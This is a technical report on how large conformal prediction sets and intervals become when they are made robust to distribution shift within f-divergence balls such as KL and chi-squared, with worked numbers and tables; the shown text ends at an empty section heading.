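# How large conformal prediction sets become when they are made robust to distribution shift within a divergence ball

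## Prediction sets that stay valid inside a divergence ball

Conformal prediction expresses a predictive model's uncertainty by returning a set of answers instead of a single one, such as a short list of classes for an image or an interval for a house price. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, often 90% or 95%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method. Much of its appeal is that the guarantee holds for any underlying model, although a bad model produces large sets.

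The guarantee needs the new data to come from the same distribution as the data used to set the size of the sets. That condition may fail when a hospital replaces its scanner or a bank's customers grow older. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. One response is to choose a distance from the original distribution and enlarge the sets until the guarantee holds for every distribution within that distance. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) worked out how to do this for a broad family of distances. The final version appeared under the same title in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2024).

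### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a variant that needs little computation, starts with a fitted model and n labelled examples that were not used to fit it, called the calibration data. The procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a conformal score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly. For regression with a fitted function μ, the usual choice is |y − μ(x)|. For classification, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for class y will do.
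2. Compute the scores of the calibration examples and sort them. Write 1 − α for the target coverage, so that α is the allowed error rate. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

A regression with ten calibration examples might have the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.1. For a target of 80%, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 2.3. If the model predicts 14 for a new input, the interval runs from 11.7 to 16.3, a length of 4.6. At 90%, the threshold is the tenth score, 3.1, and the length increases to 6.2. At 95%, the threshold would be the eleventh score, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the interval is the whole real line.

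The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new example doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list (with ties broken at random), so it is among the lowest k with probability k/(n + 1). In the 80% example, this probability is 9/11, or 81.8%.

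This probability is an average over inputs and over draws of the calibration data. The argument does not guarantee 80% coverage for each particular x, and a predictor can cover easy inputs almost always and hard ones rarely. If hard inputs become more common, coverage can therefore fall even when the relation between x and y does not change. Cauchois and colleagues tested this on nine regression datasets, using a random forest and a coverage target of 95%. Over 50 random splits of each dataset, they reweighted the test examples along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even mild reweighting often pushed coverage below the target, in some cases far below. The shift is artificial but not far-fetched, because the data already vary widely in that direction.

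### f-divergences and their scales

Making a predictor robust to every distribution near the calibration distribution P requires some measure of nearness. An f-divergence builds one from the likelihood ratio dQ/dP, the number of times as likely each outcome is under Q as under P. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it under P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ].

When Q equals P, the ratio dQ/dP is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. The choice of f determines how heavily large ratios count. The divergence ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The order of the arguments matters, and the calibration distribution P always comes second.

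The table gives f for five common divergences. Its last column gives the divergence in the simplest case, where an event has probability β under P and z under Q, and relative likelihoods within the event and within its complement are the same under P and Q.

| Divergence | f(t) | Value when one event moves from β to z |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t | z log(z/β) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − β)) |
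| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | (β − z)² / (2β(1 − β)) |
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | ∣β − z∣ |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 1 − √(βz) − √((1 − β)(1 − z)) |
| Reverse KL | −log t | β log(β/z) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − z)) |

The report uses these forms from here on, with natural logarithms, so KL is in nats. Many papers omit the factor of 1/2 and use (t − 1)² or |t − 1|, which doubles the divergence. Their radii have to be halved before comparing, because the same radius gives a different amount of protection under each convention.

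### Why the worst case is an ordinary quantile

The robust set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α under every Q in the ball. A set of the form "all y with score at most q" covers the true label exactly when that label's score is at most q, so coverage depends only on the distribution of the true label's score. Mapping an example (x, y) to its score cannot increase an f-divergence (the data processing inequality), so a ball of radius ρ around the unshifted score distribution contains the score distribution of every Q in the original ball. The remaining step is to find the largest value that the 1 − α quantile of the score can reach within the score ball.

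Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case quantile equals an ordinary quantile of the calibration distribution at a higher level β, which depends only on f, ρ and α. The shape of the score distribution, especially its tail, affects how large the threshold becomes but does not affect β.

The reason is that coverage has only two outcomes, covered and not covered. Fix a threshold that covers with probability β under P, and look for the Q nearest to P that covers with some lower probability z. Because f is convex, the nearest Q multiplies the probability of everything in the covered region by one constant, z/β, and of everything outside it by another, (1 − z)/(1 − β). Any unevenness within a region would add divergence without changing coverage. The divergence of this Q from P is

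β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)),

the quantity in the last column of the table. Neither the model nor the data distribution appears in it.

Now set z = 1 − α. The expression becomes the smallest radius at which a shift can lower coverage from β to the target, and it grows as β moves up from 1 − α. The inflated level is therefore the largest β between 1 − α and 1 for which

β f((1 − α)/β) + (1 − β) f(α/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

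If the solution β is below 1, the least favourable Q in the ball lowers coverage to exactly 1 − α. At any level below β, some Q in the ball would lower coverage below this target. Bisection solves for β quickly for any f. For chi-squared, β satisfies β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − α, which reduces to a quadratic. For total variation, β is 1 − α + ρ, capped at 1.

For a target coverage of 80% and a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the condition gives β ≈ 0.896. The least favourable shift multiplies the probability of covered outcomes by 0.89 and that of misses by 1.93, which raises the miss rate from 10.4% to 20%. The standard set, calibrated at 80%, could fall to about 67% coverage in the same ball.

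With a finite sample, the user runs the split conformal procedure with β in place of 1 − α. For the ten scores above, 11 × 0.896 = 9.86 rounds up to 10, so the threshold moves from 2.3 to 3.1 and every interval grows by about a third. The basic construction of Cauchois and colleagues omits the n + 1 from this rule and takes the β quantile of the n scores. In the example that is again the ninth score, and their theorem then guarantees only 69.6% coverage across the ball. They bound the shortfall by a constant divided by n + 1. The constant here is about 1.3, so with 1,000 calibration examples the guarantee falls short by at most 0.13 of a percentage point. They also give a corrected set, which raises the level by a factor of 1 + 1/n and has the full guarantee. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) extends the method to treat shifts in the inputs separately, and reaches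 the same correction by adding one infinite score to the calibration scores.

These results take the radius ρ as given, but in practice someone has to supply or estimate it. If ρ is too small, coverage is still at least the smallest z that the two-outcome expression allows at the true divergence. If the true chi-squared divergence in the worked case were 0.1, twice the assumed radius, coverage would be at least 76% with ample calibration data.

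With an f-divergence, one can compute β before seeing any data. A Wasserstein ball doesn't allow this, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move. Cauchois and colleagues show how to compute the worst-case quantile for a Wasserstein ball too, but the calculation needs the scores themselves, since the result depends on how far below the threshold they lie.

### Factors of two in the published formulas

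Formulas taken from these papers need checking for a factor of ½ in the divergence. In their first preprint, Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with ½(t − 1)², but a page later they attach the closed form β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) to f(t) = (t − 1)². Substituting (t − 1)² into the two-outcome expression gives √(ρβ(1 − β)) for the second term, without the 2, so the printed formula belongs to ½(t − 1)². The revised preprint keeps the wrong label. A reader who measures the radius with (t − 1)² and then uses the printed formula gets more protection than intended. In the worked case, this gives a level of 0.896 where 0.874 would have been enough.

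For total variation, the mistake is in the opposite direction. Ai and Ren define it with ½|t − 1| and say that their full coverage guarantee holds when α ≥ ρ/2. On that scale, a shift of radius ρ can lower the coverage of any finite threshold by ρ, so the condition should be α ≥ ρ. The condition α ≥ ρ/2 fits |t − 1|, the form for which the revised text of Cauchois and colleagues raises the level by ρ/2. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, the printed condition holds, yet a shifted distribution can put 15% of its probability beyond any finite threshold, so only the trivial set is guaranteed to reach 90% coverage. Ai and Ren use KL in their simulations and data applications, so the error does not affect their reported results.

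The revision dropped the first preprint's requirement that the function f grow faster than linearly, which had excluded total variation, squared Hellinger and reverse KL. It also corrected the level for the ordinary conformal quantile from (1 + 1/n)α to (1 + 1/n)(1 − α).

### Measuring the size of a set

Coverage alone is a poor measure of a robust method, because a prediction set containing every possible outcome has perfect coverage. Ai and Ren look for the shortest possible intervals with coverage at or above the target.

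The usual measure of set size in classification is the mean number of labels per test input. How informative that size is depends on the number of classes, since five labels out of ten rule out much less than five out of a thousand. In regression, the usual measure is the mean interval length, in the units of the outcome. Lengths from different datasets are not directly comparable, but ratios of robust to standard interval length are.

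A single infinite interval makes the mean length infinite. When Ai and Ren simulated the method of Cauchois and colleagues, it often returned infinite intervals. For their plots, they replaced each infinite length with 17, an upper bound on the finite lengths that had occurred, so the plotted average depends partly on the number 17. The share of trivial sets does not have this problem, and a mean length is hard to interpret without that share.

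The share of trivial sets behaves differently depending on the score. With the score |y − μ(x)| and a single threshold q, every interval from one calibration sample has length 2q, so either all of them are infinite or none is. The share of trivial sets is then the share of calibration samples that produce an infinite threshold, and averaging over more test inputs does not make its estimate more precise. Classification sets vary in size across inputs even with the same threshold, because more labels score below the threshold when the model is unsure. A robust classifier can therefore return all the classes for hard inputs while still returning one or two for easy ones.

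## How fast the required coverage level rises with the radius

The equation for β involves only f, the radius and α, so computing β at any radius requires no data. The effect of the radius is easier to see in 1 − β, the miss rate that the robust set may have on the calibration distribution. This permitted miss rate equals α at radius zero and falls as the radius grows, slowly for some divergences and very quickly for others. For a 90% target and a radius of 0.5, it is 0.85% for the chi-squared ball and 0.026% for the KL ball.

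### Small radii

Suppose the level rises by a small amount δ, from 1 − α to β = 1 − α + δ. The least favourable shift has to undo this rise. It multiplies the probability of covered outcomes by (1 − α)/β = 1 − δ/β and the probability of misses by α/(1 − β) = 1 + δ/(1 − β). Both factors are close to 1, so for a smooth f only the behaviour of f near 1 matters. In a second-order expansion of f around 1, the first-order terms cancel, because the probability that leaves the covered region is exactly the probability that the misses gain. The equation for β becomes

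f″(1) δ² / (2β(1 − β)) ≈ ρ.

For small δ, β(1 − β) is close to α(1 − α), which gives

β − (1 − α) ≈ √(2ρα(1 − α)/f″(1)).

The second derivative f″(1) is 1 for KL, chi-squared and reverse KL, and 1/4 for squared Hellinger. If a paper defines chi-squared with (t − 1)², f″(1) is 2, and using that value in the formula accounts for the different convention.

The same square-root law is well known in distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in a ball. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, expanded the worst-case mean over a KL ball in powers of the square root of the radius. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives a version for any f that is smooth near 1, in which the worst-case mean of a bounded quantity exceeds its ordinary mean by about √(2ρ · variance/f″(1)).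 If the quantity is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, its variance is β(1 − β), and the formula above follows. For unbounded losses, the expansion over a KL ball also requires finite exponential moments. Misses need no such condition because their indicator is bounded, which is consistent with β not depending on the tail of the scores.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that most divergences resemble chi-squared for likelihood ratios near 1, which is why the formula is nearly the same for so many of them. For chi-squared, the version with β(1 − β) under the square root is exact at every radius.

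With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the formula gives a rise of 1.34 percentage points, while the exact rises are 1.29 points for KL and 1.26 for chi-squared. At ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 4.24 points, while the exact rises are 3.71 for KL and 3.49 for chi-squared. Most of the gap comes from the next term in the expansion, which is −ρ(1 − 2α) for chi-squared and two thirds of that for KL. Including this term changes the estimates at ρ = 0.01 to 3.71 points for KL and 3.44 for chi-squared.

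At small radii the required level grows roughly with the square root of the radius, so it rises fastest near zero. Under KL with α = 0.1, the first 0.001 of radius raises the level by 1.3 points. Another 0.001 adds 0.15 of a point starting from a radius of 0.01, and 0.02 starting from 0.1. The same pattern holds at larger radii because the required level β is a concave function of the radius ρ, as Cauchois and colleagues note in an appendix.

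Part of this steepness comes from how the radius is measured. If the likelihood ratio is 1 + ηΔ for some fixed pattern Δ, a smooth divergence grows in proportion to η². A shift ten times as strong then needs about a hundred times the radius, and the rise in β is roughly proportional to η. With total variation, the divergence grows in proportion to η, and β rises by exactly ρ until it reaches 1. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove more generally that if the divergence grows as the m-th power of the perturbation, the worst-case mean grows as the m-th root of the radius.

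The standard deviation of the loss sets the slope for smooth divergences, and the range between its largest and smallest values sets it for total variation. Here the loss is a miss indicator, which is 1 when the prediction set misses the true value and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation at the target level is √(α(1 − α)), so the slope under a smooth divergence depends on α. Its range is 1 for every α, so under total variation the required coverage level rises by one percentage point for each 0.01 of radius.

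The size of the calibration sample also limits how much a very small radius matters. With n calibration examples, a standard set's actual coverage on the calibration distribution varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n). When f″(1) = 1, a radius of 1/(2n) raises β by the same amount. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that radius is 0.0005, and both the standard deviation and the increase in β are 0.95 percentage points. With a much smaller radius, the increase in β is small compared with the sampling variation. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* finds the same threshold for robust optimization in general, where a radius that shrinks faster than 1/n has no effect in the limit and one that shrinks more slowly outweighs the sampling error. Under total variation, the comparable radius is of order 1/√n, which is 0.0095 in this example.

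### Large radii and the cost of making misses common

At larger radii, what matters is how fast f grows far from 1. Let M = α/(1 − β) be the factor by which the least favourable shift multiplies the probability of a miss. The misses contribute (1 − β) f(M) to the divergence, which equals

α · f(M)/M.

Covered outcomes contribute only a bounded amount to the divergence, because their likelihood ratio stays between 1 − α and 1. Missed outcomes contribute f(M)/M per unit of miss probability under the shifted distribution, so the growth of f(M)/M with M determines how large M can be for a given radius.

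Suppose that misses have probability 1 in 10,000 on the calibration distribution, and a shift raises this to 1 in 10. The shift has a KL divergence of 0.60, a chi-squared divergence of 50 and a total variation of 0.0999. If the misses had started a hundred times rarer, at 1 in a million, the KL divergence would rise only to 1.06, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 5,000 and the total variation would barely change, at 0.1000. A KL ball of moderate radius therefore contains shifts that make extremely rare misses common, and the only way to guard against them is to make misses even rarer on the calibration data.

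| Shift model | f(M)/M for large M | Permitted miss rate 1 − β at large radius |
|---|---|---|
| KL | log M | exp(−(ρ + H(α))/α) |
| Chi-squared | M/2 | α²/(2(ρ + α)) |
| Power divergence of order k > 1 | M^(k−1)/(k(k − 1)) | (α^k/(k(k − 1)ρ))^(1/(k−1)) |
| Total variation | 1/2 | α − ρ, then 0 |
| Bounded likelihood ratio Γ | 0 up to Γ, infinite beyond | α/Γ |

For KL, write out the equation for β and collect the terms that contain only α. They add up to −H(α), where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is the entropy in nats of a coin with bias α. What is left is

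−(1 − α) log β − α log(1 − β) = ρ + H(α).

When β is near 1, log β is negligible, and solving for the permitted miss rate 1 − β gives the exponential in the table. With α = 0.1, H(α) is 0.325. At ρ = 0.1, the approximation gives a permitted miss rate of 1.43%, compared with the exact value of 1.66%. At ρ = 0.5, the relative error is about 0.2%. Each increase of α log 2 in the radius halves the permitted miss rate. For a 90% target, that increase is only 0.069, and an increase of 0.23 divides the rate by ten.

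The chi-squared equation has an exact solution. With u = 1 − β it reads

(1 + 2ρ)u² − 2(α + ρ)u + α² = 0,

and the smaller root is

1 − β = [α + ρ − √(ρ² + 2ρα(1 − α))] / (1 + 2ρ).

For small ρ, the term 2ρα(1 − α) dominates under the root in this expression, so the square-root law holds again. For large ρ, the expression approaches α²/(2(ρ + α)), which at α = 0.1 and ρ = 1 gives 0.455%, compared with the exact value of 0.457%. Doubling a large radius therefore roughly halves the permitted miss rate, whereas under KL it squares the exponential factor.

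Power divergences fill in the range around these two cases. The one of order k has f(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is chi-squared at k = 2. Its equation for β simplifies, because the likelihood ratio always averages 1 under P:

(1 − α)^k β^(1−k) + α^k (1 − β)^(1−k) = 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

At large radii the second term on the left dominates, so the permitted miss rate 1 − β shrinks like ρ to the power −1/(k − 1). Doubling the radius divides it by about 1.4 for k = 3, by 2 for k = 2 and by 4 for k = 1.5. As k approaches 1, f approaches the KL function and 1/(k − 1) grows without bound, so the power-law decay gets faster and approaches the exponential decay for KL. For k below 1, which includes squared Hellinger and reverse KL, f grows at most linearly and β reaches 1 at a finite radius.

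A bounded likelihood ratio limits the ratio at every point rather than on average. If no event becomes more than Γ times as likely, a miss rate of 1 − β can rise to at most Γ(1 − β), and setting this equal to α gives 1 − β = α/Γ. A 90% target therefore needs a level of 95% for Γ = 2 and 99% for Γ = 10. Gotoh and colleagues derive the same bound from a general result that, under such a cap, the worst-case mean is the average over the worst 1/Γ share of outcomes, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. When misses make up less than 1/Γ of outcomes, they all fall within that worst share and make up Γ(1 − β) of it.

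Studies of hidden confounding usually also require the ratio to be at least 1/Γ. Under Gotoh and colleagues' formula for two-sided bounds, this lower bound doesn't change the required level for any α up to one half. Ai and Ren object that a pointwise bound can be conservative, because Γ has to cover the largest ratio anywhere. For example, a shift might make a one-in-a-million event a hundred times as likely and leave everything else nearly unchanged. The bounded-ratio model then needs Γ = 100, so a 90% target requires a level of 99.9%. The KL divergence of the same shift is 0.00036, for which a level of 90.8% is enough.

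### Levels for a 90% target

The next table gives β for six divergences, calculated for this report by solving the equation for β at each radius. Where β is very close to 1, the table shows 1 − β instead.

| Divergence | α | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.983 | 1 − 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 1 − 1.8×10⁻⁶ |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.973 | 0.9915 | 0.9954 |
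| Power divergence, k = 3 | 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.9991 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.1 | 0.968 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.910 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.9973 | 1 − 8.6×10⁻⁷ | 1 − 3.9×10⁻¹¹ |

At ρ = 0.01, the required coverage levels for the four divergences with f″(1) = 1 differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, as the small-radius formula predicts. They have separated by ρ = 0.1, and at ρ = 1 the permitted miss rate under chi-squared is about 2,600 times that under KL. Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01 in one set of experiments because this was roughly the median chi-squared divergence their reweighting produced across nine regression datasets. With their 95% target, that radius requires a level of about 97%.

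### The role of α

At ρ = 1, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the permitted miss rate by 3.8 under chi-squared divergence and by about 45,000 under KL. The chi-squared factor is close to the 4 that α² suggests. The KL factor is much larger because α sits in the denominator of the exponent. At this radius, 95% coverage under KL requires a threshold that the calibration distribution exceeds four times in a hundred billion draws.

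Most of this dependence disappears if the radius is measured in units of α, because for small α the factor M depends almost entirely on ρ/α. For example, α = 0.1 with ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 with ρ = 0.05 both give a permitted miss rate of about a sixth of α under KL and about 27% of α under chi-squared. A radius of 0.1 is therefore moderate for a 90% target but very large for a 99.9% target.

The same ratio limits the small-radius formula. Dividing the predicted rise by α gives √(2ρ(1 − α)/α) when f″(1) = 1, and this reaches 1 at a radius slightly above α/2. At that radius the formula gives a required level of 1, which would permit no misses. This is wrong for both KL and chi-squared. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 it gives an impossible level of 1.034. The formula is reliable only for radii far below α/2, which is a small range when the target is strict. A chi-squared radius of 0.001 removes 13% of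 the permitted misses when the target is 90%, but 36% when the target is 99%.

### Equal radii are not equal shifts

At the same radius, the table gives a lower required coverage level for chi-squared than for KL. This does not mean that chi-squared robustness is less demanding, because the two balls contain different shifts. The least favourable shift in the KL ball of radius 1 has a chi-squared divergence of about 2,800, so the coverage level in the chi-squared row at ρ = 1 offers no protection against it.

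The squared Hellinger row shows the problem even for mild shifts. Since f″(1) is 1/4 for squared Hellinger, a small shift's squared Hellinger divergence is only about a quarter of its KL divergence. A KL radius of 0.01 is therefore comparable to a Hellinger radius of 0.0025, which gives a level of 0.938, almost the same as KL's 0.937.

Reading the curves backwards, from calibration level to radius, avoids the false comparison. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage after a shift and calibrates at 99%. The equation for β then gives the largest radius at which the set still guarantees 90% coverage. This radius is 0.144 in KL, 0.409 in chi-squared, 0.09 in total variation, and a likelihood ratio of up to 10. The same set has all four guarantees at once.

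### Sensitivity to errors in the level and the radius

When the required coverage level β is close to 1, a small shortfall can noticeably weaken the guarantee. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, if the threshold covers only β − 0.001 of the calibration distribution, the guaranteed coverage under chi-squared drops from 90% to 89.4%. Under KL it drops to 86.6%, because the permitted miss rate was only 0.026% and the shortfall makes the actual rate almost five times as high.

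The method of Ai and Ren reweights the calibration examples to match the new inputs, using estimated weights. Their bound on the lost coverage is half the average error in the weights, multiplied by the slope of worst-case coverage with respect to the calibration level. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this slope is 2.7 for KL and 2.3 for chi-squared. At ρ = 0.5 it is 63 for KL and 6.4 for chi-squared, so the same error in the weights weakens the KL guarantee about ten times as much as the chi-squared guarantee.

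The radius is usually the least certain input. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses robust conformal prediction to steer a simulated vehicle around moving obstacles, notes that the size of the shift is unknown without prior knowledge and that the radius can be treated as a tuning parameter. Under KL, the required coverage level is very sensitive to this choice. For a 90% target, raising the radius from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the permitted miss rate by 63% under KL, compared with about 15% under chi-squared.

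## From a higher coverage level to a larger set

A 90% target and a KL radius of 0.5 require a coverage level of 99.974% for any model, but the size of the set at that level depends on the model. If the residuals are Gaussian, the robust interval is 2.2 times as wide as the standard one. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, it is 8.6 times as wide.

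### Interval widths under three kinds of noise

With the score |y − μ(x)|, the half-width q of every interval is the β quantile of the absolute residuals. The table shows q for a 90% target with unlimited calibration data, under three noise distributions with unit scale. Under Laplace noise, the absolute residuals are exponentially distributed.

| Noise | Ball | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
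|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | KL | 1.645 | 1.86 | 2.40 | 3.65 | 4.78 |
| Gaussian | Chi-squared | 1.645 | 1.84 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Laplace | KL | 2.30 | 2.77 | 4.10 | 8.25 | 13.25 |
| Laplace | Chi-squared | 2.30 | 2.73 | 3.60 | 4.77 | 5.39 |
| Student t, 3 d.f. | KL | 2.35 | 2.89 | 4.87 | 20.3 | 108 |
| Student t, 3 d.f. | Chi-squared | 2.35 | 2.85 | 4.04 | 6.20 | 7.69 |

The standard intervals under Laplace and Student t noise are almost the same, so a user could not tell the two distributions apart from those intervals alone. At a KL radius of 1, the robust interval has a half-width of 13 under Laplace noise and 108 under Student t noise.

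At small radii the tail hardly matters. A small rise δ in the level raises the threshold by about δ/h, where h is the density of the scores at the standard threshold. With the square-root law for δ, the increase is √(2ρα(1 − α))/h for KL and chi-squared. For Gaussian noise h is 0.206, so a radius of 0.001 should add 0.065 to the half-width, and the exact figure for KL is 0.066.

The growth at large radii follows from solving P(S > q) = u for the threshold q, where S is the score of the true label and u = 1 − β is the permitted miss rate. For Gaussian residuals with standard deviation σ, the main factor in the tail probability is exp(−q²/(2σ²)), so q is about σ√(2 log(1/u)). Under KL, log(1/u) is close to (ρ + H(α))/α, where the ρ term dominates at large radii. Under chi-squared, 1/u is close to 2ρ/α². The same substitutions work for the other tails.

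| Upper tail of the score | Threshold at miss rate u | Growth in a KL ball | Growth in a chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | about σ√(2 log(1/u)) | σ√(2ρ/α) | σ√(2 log(2ρ/α²)) |
| Exponential, scale b | b log(1/u) | bρ/α | b log(2ρ/α²) |
| Power law, index a | proportional to u^(−1/a) | proportional to exp(ρ/(aα)) | proportional to ρ^(1/a) |

Under Laplace noise with α = 0.1, each further 0.1 of KL radius adds one unit to the half-width. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a power-law tail of index 3, so its half-width doubles with every 0.21 of KL radius. In a chi-squared ball, doubling the radius multiplies the Student t half-width by only about 1.26. The Gaussian formula is cruder, giving a half-width of 4.47 at a KL radius of 1, where the exact value is 4.78, and 8.94 at a radius of 4, where the exact value is 9.03.

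### One formula for the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare large values, covers these cases with a single approximation. Above a high threshold, most distributions come close to a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it to estimate score quantiles beyond the range of the calibration data. If the approximation already holds at the standard threshold q₀, their quantile formula puts the robust threshold at

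q₀ + (σ/ξ)(M^ξ − 1), with M = α/(1 − β).

M is the factor by which the worst-case shift multiplies the miss rate, so the radius and the divergence affect the width only through M. A power-law tail with index a has ξ = 1/a. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, and the added width is σ log M. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper bound, and the added width never exceeds σ/|ξ|, however large the radius.

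For a 90% target and a KL radius of 1, M is about 57,000. The added width is 4.4σ for ξ = −0.2, 10.9σ for ξ = 0, 40σ for ξ = 0.2 and 112σ for ξ = 1/3. Estimates of ξ from a few dozen large scores can easily be wrong by 0.1 or more, so a width calculated at such a radius is little better than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The width can also be wrong because the approximation starts too low in the tail. Gaussian noise has ξ = 0 in the limit, but an exponential fit to the largest tenth of the absolute residuals would give a half-width of 6.2 at this radius, well above the true 4.78.

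### Rare large errors

Halving all of a model's residuals halves the width of its intervals at every radius, so the ratio of robust to standard width stays the same. Improving typical predictions but not the rare bad ones can change that ratio.

Suppose that 99% of residuals are standard Gaussian and the remaining 1%, the bad cases, have a standard deviation of 10. The standard half-width is 1.68, just 2% more than without the bad cases, so a developer who compares models by their standard intervals would barely notice them. The half-width rises to 2.62 at a KL radius of 0.1, compared with 2.40 for pure Gaussian noise, and to 22.2 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 3.65. At the larger radius the permitted miss rate is 0.026%, so the interval has to cover all but 2.6% of the bad cases.

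Intervals that adapt to the input have the same problem. Conformalized quantile regression, which Pasche and colleagues build on, estimates a lower and an upper quantile for each input, then moves both outward by a common threshold. Raising the threshold widens every interval by the same amount, so the short intervals of easy inputs grow by the largest proportion.

### Estimating a threshold far out in the tail

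With 1,000 calibration examples and a KL radius of 0.1, only about 17 scores lie above the robust threshold. The half-width then varies between calibration samples by roughly 4% under Gaussian noise and 9% under Student t noise. At a radius of 0.5, even 10,000 examples leave fewer than three scores above the threshold, and with much less data the threshold is infinite.

Pasche and colleagues developed their method for this range of levels, but for applications such as floods and financial losses, and they do not consider divergence balls. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above the 95% quantile. They then set the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile they need, because the plain estimate can be too low. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, the plain estimate often gave too little coverage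 when samples were small. The most cautious version, which uses a profile-likelihood interval, reached the target coverage in every setting with Student t noise when the base model used the true quantiles. With Gaussian noise, it covered more than necessary.

They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the 99.99% coverage level, with about 1.4 exceedances expected in the test period, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite. The extrapolated intervals were finite and met the target for every base model.

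A robust predictor could use the same extrapolation with 1 − β in place of α. For a 90% target, the level required at a KL radius of 0.5 is within the tested range, but the level required at a radius of 1 is beyond it. The user would also give up the finite-sample guarantee. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes in its review of the field that coverage with this method is asymptotic and depends on assumptions about the tail.

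### Sets of labels grow in steps

In classification, raising the threshold enlarges the set for a given input only when the threshold passes the score of another label. In an invented example with ten classes, a label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. For simplicity, every input produces the same ten probabilities, though which label gets which probability varies, and these probabilities are correct. Top-k accuracy is the probability that the true label is among the model's k most likely ones.

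| Rank k of label | Accurate model: score | Accurate model: top-k accuracy | Weak model: score | Weak model: top-k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.92 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 96% | 1.61 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.91 | 98% | 2.12 | 72% |
| 4 | 4.61 | 99% | 2.53 | 80% |
| 5 | 5.30 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 86% |
| 6 | 6.21 | 99.7% | 3.00 | 91% |
| 7 | 6.50 | 99.85% | 3.22 | 95% |
| 8 | 7.13 | 99.93% | 3.51 | 98% |
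| 9 | 7.60 | 99.98% | 4.20 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 8.52 | 100% | 5.30 | 100% |

The threshold at level β is the score in the first row where top-k accuracy reaches β. The set contains the labels down to that row. The set sizes for a 90% target are below.

| Model | Ball | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | KL | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Accurate | Chi-squared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
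| Weak | KL | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak | Chi-squared | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The accurate model's sets are smaller at every radius until both models return all ten labels, but they grow by a larger factor, because the weak model's set starts with more than five labels and can't double. The ratio of robust to standard size, which is useful for intervals, can therefore make an accurate classifier look worse than a weak one.

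Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, prove that for any score that uses only a label's rank, every set has k or k − 1 labels, where k is the rank at which top-k accuracy reaches the required level. A user of such a score can therefore predict the robust size from only β and the model's top-k accuracies on the calibration distribution.

The calculation can also start from a limit on set size and find the coverage level. If a user can handle at most five labels, the accurate model reaches 99.5% coverage before any shift, which guarantees 90% coverage up to a KL radius of 0.21 or a chi-squared radius of 0.91. The weak model, also before any shift, covers only 86% with five labels, which is below the 90% target. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) also fixes a size limit and lets the coverage level vary with the data, then estimates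 the resulting miss rate from the calibration set.

### Confident mistakes

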